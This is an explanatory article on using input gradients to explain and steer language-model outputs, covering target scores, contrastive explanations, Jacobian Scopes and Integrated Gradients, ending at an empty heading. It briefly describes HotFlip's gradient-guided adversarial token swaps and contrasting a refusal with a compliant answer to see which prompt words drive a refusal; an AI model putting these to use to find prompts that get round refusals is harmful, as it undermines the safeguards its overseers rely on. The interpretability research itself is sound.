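# Using input gradients to explain and steer the text a language model writes

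## What an input gradient says about a language model

An input gradient is a set of derivatives that give the rate at which a number computed from a neural network's output changes when each part of the network's input changes slightly. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is text. Researchers use the gradient to explain a response, by finding which parts of the prompt it depended on, and to steer what the model writes, by altering its prompt, its internal vectors or the way it picks words while leaving its weights unchanged. Both uses require access to the weights, and not just the ability to send prompts and read replies, because the derivatives are computed by working backwards through the network's arithmetic.

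### How a language model produces text

A language model processes and generates tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it in the model's input. The model passes the prompt's embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token position, called a hidden state. The layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the last layer's hidden state at the last position depends on the whole prompt.

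Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write the final hidden state at the last position as y = f(x₁, …, x_T), where x₁ to x_T are the input embeddings. Multiplying y by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, gives every token a raw score called a logit (z = Wy). The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these, called log-probabilities, would be about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between log-probabilities are the same as the gaps between logits.

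This computation produces one token, and to write more, the model runs again with the chosen token added to its input. A decoder-only model, such as Llama or Mistral, therefore predicts each output token from the entire prompt plus every token it has already produced (Huang and Chan, 2026, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*). The complete output is called the response, and the part already written at a given step is called the generated prefix. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, though it can also take the most probable one.

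### One backward pass per number

Taking a gradient requires a single number to differentiate, called the target score s. For now, s is the logit of one candidate for the next token. The input gradient at position i is gᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ, a vector with as many entries as the embedding xᵢ.

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the input gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. Training needs the derivatives of the loss, a measure of error, with respect to the weights. For an input gradient, the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are taken with respect to the embeddings. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) explains that the backward pass also starts from the prediction instead of the loss. One pass gives the gradient for every token in the prompt and takes little time. On one example, with an NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics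 card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass.

Differentiating several outputs at once gives a matrix, the Jacobian. For the final hidden state y, it is J_t = ∂y/∂x_t, and the entry in row a and column b is the rate at which component a of y changes as component b of token t's embedding changes. Each row requires a separate backward pass, so a model with 2,000 numbers in its hidden state would need 2,000 passes for the full matrix. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a direction v and differentiating the single number v · y, which gives vᵀJ_t in one pass. If v is the row of W that belongs to some token, v · y is that token's logit. An input gradient is therefore the Jacobian multiplied by one direction, and it contains no information about how the output moves in the others.

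### Replacing one token with another

Close to the current input, a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line. If e is a token's embedding, g the gradient there and δ a small change to the embedding, then

s(e + δ) ≈ s(e) + g · δ

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Prompts do not allow small changes, though. Nobody can move a word by a hundredth of its embedding, and the only places to go are the embeddings of other tokens. So let δ be the whole jump from e to a candidate's embedding e′:

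predicted change in s = g · (e′ − e)

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate to attack text classifiers. In one example, changing a single letter, "mood" to "mooP", moved a news classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". The paper gives the estimate for one-hot vectors, which hold a 1 at the character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives it for token embeddings. The two forms agree because looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table.

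The formula is attractive because it saves forward passes. A prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about a million single-token swaps, and measuring each one exactly takes its own forward pass. The formula needs only one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients, and the rest is multiplication.

The estimates are rough. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports a test in which the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time. That is too inaccurate to pick the best swap, but good enough to draw up a shortlist for testing with real forward passes, which is how methods that search for better prompts use it.

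### One score per token

The gradient has one entry per embedding dimension, but most people who study text want one score per word, as *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) notes. There are two common ways to get that score.

The gradient norm is the length of the vector g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Moving the embedding a small distance ε can change the score by up to about ε times the norm, depending on the direction. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token pushed the score up or down.

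Gradient-times-input is the dot product g · e, which can be positive or negative. Setting e′ to the zero vector in the replacement formula gives a predicted change of −g · e, so gradient-times-input estimates how far the score would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero.

In a toy model with two-dimensional embeddings, suppose the gradient at some token is (0.4, −0.2), the token's embedding is (1, 2), and a candidate replacement's embedding is (3, 1).

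| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √(0.4² + 0.2²) | 0.45 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 | 0 |
| Predicted change for the candidate | 0.4 × (3 − 1) − 0.2 × (1 − 2) | 1.0 |

The token gets an attribution score of zero because its current embedding is at right angles to the gradient, so shrinking the embedding towards zero does not change the target score to first order. Swapping the token for the candidate should still raise the score by 1.0, because the step to the candidate, (2, −1), is five times the gradient and so points in the direction of steepest increase. Another candidate at (−1, 3) is equally far away in the opposite direction and would lower the score by 1.0. The gradient's norm is 0.45 regardless of the candidate.

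The increase of 1.0 is only a prediction. Suppose the true score for an embedding (a, b) were tanh(0.4a − 0.2b), an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Its gradient at (1, 2) is exactly (0.4, −0.2), but the swap to (3, 1) raises the score by only 0.76. The prediction is too high because the step is as long as the original embedding, and the curve flattens over that distance.

### Contribution and sensitivity

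The zero in the table bears on how much the token contributed to the output, and the 1.0 bears on which change to the token would move the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go to the second investment. But gradient-times-input gives $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second, so the first accounts for most of the final sum. The two methods rank the investments in opposite order even though the model is linear.

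Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, apply the distinction to words. They use "sensitivity" for what the gradient measures and "saliency" for the effect a word actually had, which they say gradient-times-input measures. Much of the older literature uses "saliency" for the size of the gradient alone, so a paper's formula is a safer guide than the term it uses.

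*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a weak version of the local requirement. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output between a reference input and the real one, and the local requirement is that they follow the model's behaviour around the input. The choice of method therefore depends on the task. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), which describes a software toolkit, classes HotFlip's swaps as an answer to a sensitivity question, which is the kind of answer someone looking for a word to edit wants. The best token to edit can have no measured contribution, as in the toy model, and a token with a large contribution may be useless to edit if no other token's embedding lies in a helpful direction.

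The zero in the toy example may also be misleading. It is a contribution relative to the zero vector, which generally isn't the embedding of any token, and it relies on the same straight-line approximation as the 1.0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient-times-input satisfies completeness only when the function is linear. With the tanh score, the token at (3, 1) gets a gradient-times-input of 0.42, although zeroing its embedding would lower the score by 0.76. Further along the curve, the gradient shrinks almost to zero while the real effect stays close to 1, which is usually called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the extreme case of a function that has risen from 0 to 1 and gone flat, so its gradient assigns the input no contribution. Integrated Gradients addresses this problem by averaging gradients along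 a path from a reference input.

### From image classifiers to generated text

The technique came to language from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated a classifier's score for one class with a linear function around a given image, then displayed the size of the derivative at each pixel as a "saliency map". They took a large derivative to mean that a small change to the pixel would shift the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent they did. When the researchers used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had never been trained on the position of any object.

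*Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) applied the same idea to the words and sentences of a document. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), Li, Chen and colleagues computed gradients for word embeddings in sentiment classifiers. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had large gradients on the second clause and almost none on the first. Yet it classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so the negative classification must have depended on the first clause, despite its small gradients.

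A classifier processes its text once and returns a few class scores, but a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and a response may take hundreds of steps. To compute an input gradient, we must first reduce these probabilities to one target score, and different reductions generally give different gradients.

Generated tokens also become inputs. A word in the prompt may affect the tenth token of a response directly, or only through its effect on the third. Li and colleagues trained a model to reproduce its input sentence and found that, as the output grew, the source words influenced predictions less and the words already written influenced them more. By the time the model predicted "boring", the prediction depended more on the "plot" and "is" it had just written than on the word "boring" in the source. Huang and Chan add that noise in the attribution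 scores can build up from step to step.

A gradient describes a smooth change in the token probabilities, but sampling picks a single token from them. Most small changes to the probabilities leave the sampled token the same. Occasionally one changes the token, and the model then continues a different text. Even with the same prompt, two runs can produce different responses, each with its own input gradients.

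## Turning a response into one number

There are several ways to reduce a response to a target score, and they can rank the prompt's words differently, even when the response is a single token.

### Scores for a single token

The simplest target score for one token is its logit, and the alternatives are its log-probability and its probability. In the table, z_j is the logit of vocabulary token j, p_j is its probability, k is the token to explain, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings.

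| Target score | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_k | ∇z_k |
| Log-probability | log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j) | ∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j |
| Probability | p_k | p_k (∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j) |

The logit of token k doesn't reflect the scores of the other candidates. If a prompt word raises every logit by the same amount, token k's logit rises but no probability changes. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of token k's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients across the vocabulary, so it measures only token k's gain relative to the other tokens.

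Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. By gradient-times-input, prompt word A contributes +1 to all three logits, while word B contributes +0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the first token is the target, its logit gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.5. Its log-probability reverses the order, giving A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21. Using the probability instead multiplies the log-probability scores by 0.67, giving 0 and 0.14.

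The gradients of the three scores also become small under different conditions. The gradient of the log-probability equals (1 − p_k) times the gap between token k's logit gradient and the weighted average of its competitors' logit gradients. If the model gives token k a probability of 99.9%, the factor 1 − p_k is 0.001 and the gradient nearly vanishes, although the logit's gradient may still be large. The probability's gradient nearly vanishes both when p_k is close to 1 and when it is close to 0, so probability is a poor target for steering the model towards a token to which it currently gives a low probability. However, changes in probability are easy to read because they are in percentage points.

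### Scoring a whole response

For a response of T tokens, the usual target score is the log-probability of the entire sequence:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response. Each term is conditioned on the prompt and the response tokens before it. Teacher forcing computes the sum by appending the finished response to the prompt, running the model over the whole text without sampling, and reading off the log-probability of each response token. A decoder-only model makes these predictions in parallel, so one forward pass gives the sum and one backward pass gives its gradient. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the terms are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, and the sum is −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

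The response can be text the model didn't write. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that explains the most likely output by default but also accepts any string the user supplies. A researcher can therefore ask which parts of the prompt favour an answer the model never gave.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used the same score to check whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on the same prompt words as the answer itself. They computed attribution scores for the answer and for the explanation, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of commonsense questions, the average correlation was 0.18 when they perturbed the prompt to get the scores and 0.42 when they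 used a form of Integrated Gradients. So the result depends on the attribution method as well as the target score.

The sum weights all log-probabilities equally, but the factor (1 − p_k) makes some tokens contribute more to its gradient than others. Tokens that the model gave a probability near 1 add little, and tokens with likely alternatives tend to dominate. Sometimes these are the tokens of interest, such as a name or a verdict, but they may equally be the first word of a sentence, where "The" and "In" were both likely.

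Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-probability. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this version in MExGen. For a single fixed response, the division shrinks every attribution score by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. However, it can change which of two responses scores higher. For example, a 40-token response averaging −0.3 per token has a total of −12, which is lower than the −5 total of a 10-token response averaging −0.5, despite its higher average.

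### When contributions cancel

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a prompt token's contribution to the whole response is the total of its contributions to each output token. Suppose one prompt token contributes +0.6, +0.1, −0.5 and −0.2 to the log-probabilities of four output tokens. Its total is 0, so it made this exact response neither more nor less likely. But it still affected the model's predictions, by making the first two output tokens more likely and the last two less likely.

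The same thing happens in real data. Miglani and colleagues gave a model the prompt "David lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and scored the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They used Shapley values, which measure a word's effect by adding it to many different subsets of the other words. Shapley values are not gradients, but they add up in the same way.

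| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Total of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| City | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| State | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Occupation | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.59 |
| Pronoun | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

The city has the largest effect on both golf and hiking, but its total is the closest to zero, so ranking by the size of the total would put it last.

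One remedy is to keep a separate attribution score for every pair of prompt token and output token, which requires a backward pass for each output token. Adding the absolute values then gives the four-token example a total of 1.4 instead of 0. Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to score only the span in question. In the example, the first two output tokens together give +0.7 and the last two give −0.7.

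### Why this output and not that one

Even a single token's log-probability reflects several properties of that token at once. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", which is a verb, has the "-ing" form, and names something dogs do and people want stopped. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that gradient-times-input usually gives the highest score to the word immediately before the prediction, here "from". That word explains the "-ing", but not why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

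Their solution was a contrastive score, which brought an older idea from philosophy to language models. The target score is the log-probability of the output minus that of a chosen alternative, called the foil:

s = log p(target) − log p(foil) = z_target − z_foil

The two sides are equal because both log-probabilities subtract the same term, log Σ_j exp(z_j). So for a single token, the difference is the same whether it is computed from logits or log-probabilities. Word A from the three-token vocabulary example, which raised all the logits equally, gets exactly 0 against any foil. In the barking example, the foil "crying" highlights "dog", and the foil "walking" highlights "stop". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the same logit difference as its target but divides it among the input tokens by a different method.

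Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, where one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should give "teenagers" a high score. Contrastive scores identified such words better than ordinary scores did on both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The advantage grew as that word got farther from the predicted one. The test assumes that the models rely on the words a grammarian would point to, which is plausible for agreement, but the test cannot confirm it.

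They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient-times-input and 65.6% with its contrastive form. The gain is small, and when GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, the students were right only 52% of the time even with the contrastive explanation.

The same subtraction works for whole responses. To find out why a model refused a request, one can score the refusal and a compliant answer by teacher forcing, then differentiate the difference between the two scores. If the responses begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel, and only the terms after the split contribute. Dividing each score by the length of its response can change the ranking of the prompt tokens, which it never does for a single response.

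A contrastive score compares the target only with the chosen foil. It can rise because the target became more likely or because the foil became less likely, and it can be large even when both are very unlikely.

### Targets that don't name a token

Often no single next token is the right one to explain. A translator might have five acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and choosing one to compute the gradient for would be arbitrary. Liu and colleagues offer three targets, which they call Jacobian Scopes, each a direction in the space of the final hidden state y. The attribution scores are gradient norms, so they have no sign.

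Semantic Scope uses the logit of one token. In one example, Llama 3.2 links the word "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope concerns the whole next-token distribution. The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Differentiating it at the real prompt is useless, because the unchanged distribution sits at the minimum, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. Every token would get a score of 0. Liu and colleagues look at the curvature instead, through the Fisher information matrix:

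F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

W is the matrix that turns y into logits, p is the vector of probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. F gives the rate at which the distribution changes when y moves a little in any direction. The method finds the direction u₁ in which the distribution changes fastest, treats u₁ as a constant, and differentiates u₁ · y. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly and required 256 times as many backward passes.

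Temperature Scope uses the length of y as its target score to explain the model's confidence. Because the logits are Wy, lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, from 0.83 to 0.44. Liu and colleagues designed this target for prompts that are lists of numbers, where the model's prediction forms a bell curve over perhaps twenty values, whose width represents the uncertainty. In ordinary text, a prompt word can also make the model more confident by turning y towards one answer, which Temperature Scope does not measure. Differentiating the entropy captures both effects, and the Captum library accepts entropy as a custom target.

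To compare these targets, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets, one of narrative passages and one of German–English translations. Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of two older methods, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient-times-input, in 10 of the 12 model–dataset combinations. Neither Scope uses the identity of the correct token, so their success on a test of that token's log-probability is surprising. Their explanation is that the words that change the whole distribution are mostly the ones its likely tokens depend on.

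The margins were often small, though. On the summary measure, where lower is better, the smallest Llama model's scores on the narrative passages were −1.30 for Semantic Scope, −1.32 for the other two Scopes, −1.28 for gradient-times-input and −0.26 for removing tokens at random. Liu and colleagues also picked the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods using the same results they then tested, which gives the Scopes a slight advantage.

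### Scores that compare texts

All the targets so far require the model's logits, and many commercial models return only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the word "scalarizer" for any function that turns an output into a number. One of theirs is the length-normalised log-probability. The others compare the original response with the response the model gives to an altered prompt:

- Sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts.
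- BERTScore is another similarity measure, computed with the language model BERT.
- BARTScore is the log-probability that a helper model would write the original response if it were given the new one. A variant called SUMM uses a summarisation model as the helper.
- Log NLI comes from a classifier that judges whether the original response implies the new one.

MExGen drops a phrase or sentence from the prompt, lets the model respond again and compares the new response with the original. In the paper's example, the model is given a passage about Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the score falls from 1.0 to 0.01.

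Of these scalarizers, only the log-probability has a usable gradient with respect to the prompt. The others often use differentiable neural networks, but the earlier step that turns the model's probabilities into definite tokens isn't differentiable. The similarity therefore has a derivative of 0 almost everywhere and jumps wherever a token changes. Perturbation still works because its changes are large enough to alter the text. Averaging the comparison over many sampled responses also smooths out the jumps and gives an expected outcome that has a gradient.

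The two kinds of scalarizer give noticeably different explanations. For a summarisation model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 between attribution scores from the log-probability and those from the text comparisons, while the scores from Sim and BERTScore had a correlation of 0.91 with each other. Some difference is expected. If a changed prompt led the model to write "Houston is where she was born and raised", the meaning would be the same, but the log-probability of the original wording might be much lower.

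They recommend the log-probability when it is available, because its rankings performed best when judged by the other scalarizers. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose the log-probability. People may care more about the meaning than the wording, but the survey measured only which explanation looked right to the practitioners, who had no way to check it against the model.

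### Five choices behind every attribution score

An attribution score depends on several things, including the target score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five and calls the full set a contract. Its example is a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir."

| Choice | One way to explain "noir" |
|---|---|
| Score | The log-probability of "noir" |
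| What stays fixed | The generated prefix "Le chien est" |
| Output explained | The token "noir" |
| Generation process | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | The tokens of the prompt |

The model still receives the fixed parts of its input at their real values, but the attribution method doesn't vary or score them. Under the contract in the table, most of the credit goes to "black". If the generated prefix is also eligible for credit, much of it moves to "Le chien est", which helps to predict "noir" but doesn't show where its meaning came from. The process matters because some models, such as diffusion language models, don't write from left to right. They fill in a whole passage over several rounds, so there is no next token to explain.

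By this account, the three Jacobian Scopes are the same method and differ only in the score. A tool's name does not always identify the score being explained. Nguyen places Captum among the methods that explain a single next token, whereas Miglani and colleagues define its target as the log-probability of a whole string. Readers of a Captum plot need to know which of these the user asked for.

Nguyen measured how much the choice of score matters by varying only the score. He used OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered the first 120 validation questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each, always choosing the most probable next token. He used Integrated Gradients with zero embeddings as the baseline, then compared how the scores ranked the prompt tokens.

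| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

So between two and three of the five most important prompt tokens typically change with the score. For any given prompt, all three scores rank the candidates for the next token in the same order, but attribution depends on how a score changes as the prompt changes. The logit and the log-probability can change differently because the log-probability also depends on every competing logit, as words A and B showed.

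The gap between log-probability and probability, the largest of any pair, has another cause. Probability is the exponential of log-probability, so at any given input their gradients differ only by the factor p_k, which is the same for every prompt token. Plain gradient norms or gradient-times-input would therefore rank the prompt tokens identically for both. Integrated Gradients ranks them differently because it averages gradients over several inputs, and p_k differs between those inputs.

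Suppose there are only two such inputs, and the target token has a probability of 0.1 at the first and 0.9 at the second. One prompt word contributes 3 to the log-probability at the first input and 0 at the second, while another contributes 1 at each. The averages are 1.5 and 1.0, so the first word ranks higher. To get the contributions to the probability instead, we multiply each number by the token's probability at that input. The averages become 0.15 and 0.5, so the second word ranks higher. Using the probability gives most weight to the part of the path where the token is already likely.

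The algebra does not depend on the model, but the exact correlations call for some caution because they come from one attribution method, one fairly small model and short factual answers. Nguyen also reports that Integrated Gradients attributions on this model don't sum closely to the change in output, because the choice of sub-networks changes along the integration path. Part of the disagreement may therefore be numerical error, though the rankings still beat random ones in his deletion tests.

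### Which score to use

| Question | Target score |
|---|---|
| Why this token and not a particular other one? | Contrastive score with the other token as the foil |
| What made this token likely among all the candidates? | Its log-probability |
| What made this exact response likely? | Summed log-probability, with the scores for each output token kept separate |
| Why this response and not a longer or shorter one? | Difference between the length-normalised log-probabilities |
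| Which words could change the next token, whatever it turns out to be? | Fisher Scope |
| What makes the model sure or unsure? | Entropy, or Temperature Scope for numerical prompts |
| Which words determine the meaning of the response, however the model phrases it? | A text comparison such as BERTScore, with perturbation |

The raw logit is not in the table because it rarely matches a question people ask. It is useful when the model is so certain that the log-probability's gradient has almost vanished, but a contrastive score has the same advantage and also accounts for a competitor. For steering, raising a token's logit can fail to make the token more likely, because the same edit may raise the competing logits just as much. The log-probability and the contrastive score don't have this problem.

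Most questions need narrowing before any of these scores can be applied. For example, "Why did the summary get the date wrong?" is too broad because it doesn't define a number to differentiate. A narrower version uses the summary up to the date as the generated prefix, and the log-probability of the wrong date minus that of the right one as the score. If we compute attributions only for the source document, they show which of its words favoured the wrong date.

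## Computing attribution scores for the prompt

Once the target score is defined, computing attributions is mostly routine. The main remaining decision is whether to take the gradient only at the real prompt or average it over a series of altered prompts.

### The procedure

Suppose the target score is the summed log-probability of a response the model has already written.

1. Save the response as token numbers. Saving only the text is risky, because splitting it into tokens again may give different tokens from the ones the model generated.
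2. Look up the embeddings of the prompt and the response, join them into one sequence, and feed these vectors to the model in place of the token numbers. A token number is an integer, so there is no derivative with respect to it.
3. Run the model once by teacher forcing. The logits that predict a response token are at the position before it. Reading them one place off gives plausible-looking scores for the wrong tokens.
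4. Compute the target score and backpropagate it to the embeddings.
5. Reduce the gradient vector at each prompt position to one number.
6. Combine the token scores into scores for words, sentences or sections of the prompt.

The backward pass also produces gradients for the response tokens, since those tokens are inputs too. Explaining the response by its prompt alone requires only the gradients for the prompt tokens.

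With chat models, software wraps the user's text in template tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. In Nguyen's question-answering experiments, these tokens received 36% of the total absolute attribution, more than the question did. Much of that share went to the marker that opens the sequence, which draws a lot of attention in many models even though it carries no content. Omitting the template tokens makes a plot easier to read but inflates every other token's percentage.

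### Norms and signed sums

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to carry out step 5. Two measure the size of the gradient by adding up either the absolute values of its entries or their squares. The third, gradient-times-input, is a signed sum.

The scores use the squared length of the gradient rather than the length because squared lengths add up across tokens. If a word consists of two tokens whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the gradient for the whole word has length 5, not 7. The squared lengths, 9 and 16, add up to the word's squared length, 25. Absolute values add up in the same way.

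Adding token scores favours long passages when the scores are never negative. A 40-token sentence with 0.1 per token totals 4, which beats the total of 3 for a three-token sentence with 1 per token. Averaging ranks the short sentence first. The total is better for judging which sentence matters more as a whole, and the average is better for finding where the important words are concentrated.

Positive and negative scores can cancel when summed over a sentence of the prompt, just as they can over output tokens. Reporting separate positive and negative totals avoids this.

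### One backward pass or many

Summing the log-probabilities before differentiating takes one backward pass for the whole response. Keeping a separate score for each output token takes one backward pass per token, although all of them can reuse the same forward pass. Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for one backward pass, so separate scores for a 200-token response would take 5.4 seconds.

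A compromise that takes less compute is to run one backward pass per sentence of the response. With gradient-times-input, the sentence scores add up exactly to the scores for the whole response. Gradient norms don't add up this way, because gradients for different sentences can cancel. For example, if a prompt token's gradients for two output sentences are equal and opposite, each has a positive norm, but the gradient of the summed score is zero.

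### Integrated Gradients

None of these reductions helps if the gradient itself is zero. Let a and b stand for two statements of the same fact in a prompt, each equal to 1 when the statement is present and 0 when it is absent. Let the target score be

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The function f is 1 when at least one statement is present and 0 when neither is. Its derivative is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. When both statements are in the prompt, a = b = 1, so both derivatives are 0. The gradient norm and gradient-times-input therefore give both statements a score of 0, although removing both would change f from 1 to 0.

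Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for absent information, to the real input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and i indexes one entry of one token's embedding. A token's attribution score is the sum of Aᵢ over the entries of its embedding.

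With a baseline of a = b = 0, both inputs equal α along the line, so both derivatives equal 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance each input travels, which is 1, gives each statement a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This equality is called completeness, and it holds for any function that is smooth enough along the line.

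Deleting either statement alone leaves f unchanged, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that deleting one statement would lower f by 0.5.

### How many steps to take

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at n points on the line. Nguyen divides the line into n equal steps and takes the gradient at the far end of each. In the example, this gives each statement a score of (n − 1)/(2n), which is 0 with one step, 0.45 with ten and 0.49 with fifty. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step would give exactly 0.5 here, because the derivative falls at a constant rate.

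With one step and a baseline of zero embeddings, Nguyen's version uses only the gradient at the real input, so it is the same as gradient-times-input.

Completeness helps check whether the number of steps is large enough. The residual is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in f, usually given as a percentage of that change. With ten steps, the scores in the example add up to 0.9, so the residual is 10%. If doubling the number of steps shrinks the residual, the original number was too small. If the residual stays large no matter how many steps there are, the error has another cause.

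Each step of Integrated Gradients needs its own forward and backward pass because the input changes. For a 200-token response, 50 steps take 50 backward passes to compute the summed score, but 10,000 to compute a separate score for each output token. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps to save memory. On film reviews that Llama 3.1 8B labelled with a single word, Integrated Gradients took 6.45 seconds per review, compared with 0.63 seconds for gradient-times-input.

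### Choosing a baseline

An attribution score from Integrated Gradients helps explain the difference in the model's output between the prompt and the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the score explains. A token whose embedding equals its baseline always gets a score of 0, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. Nguyen uses this to keep the generated prefix fixed, setting the prefix's baseline to its real embeddings.

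Zero embeddings are a common, easy-to-implement baseline, but the model wasn't trained on sequences of zero vectors, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output for the prompt and this baseline output.

The embedding of the padding token, which software adds to make texts in a batch equally long, at least belongs to the vocabulary. But training usually hides padding from the rest of the model, so the model has little chance to learn that it means "nothing here".

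A mask token can be better if the model learned during training that it stands for missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this argument for Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Training replaces random tokens, sometimes all of them, with a mask token, and the model learns to reconstruct the originals. Partly or fully masked inputs are therefore ordinary for the model, and its output on them is a real prediction made without the masked information.

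That is a good reason to prefer the mask as the baseline, but the points halfway between its embedding and a word's embedding are still not tokens. The argument also comes from Guide Labs, which developed the model and employs Nguyen. His experiments used zero embeddings, so they don't test the argument. Standard decoder-only models such as Llama have no trained mask token.

Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because it requires choosing a baseline. Earlier work in computer vision had found that the baseline can greatly affect the quality of an explanation, and someone who doesn't already know the right explanation has no way to tune the baseline.

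### Choosing a path

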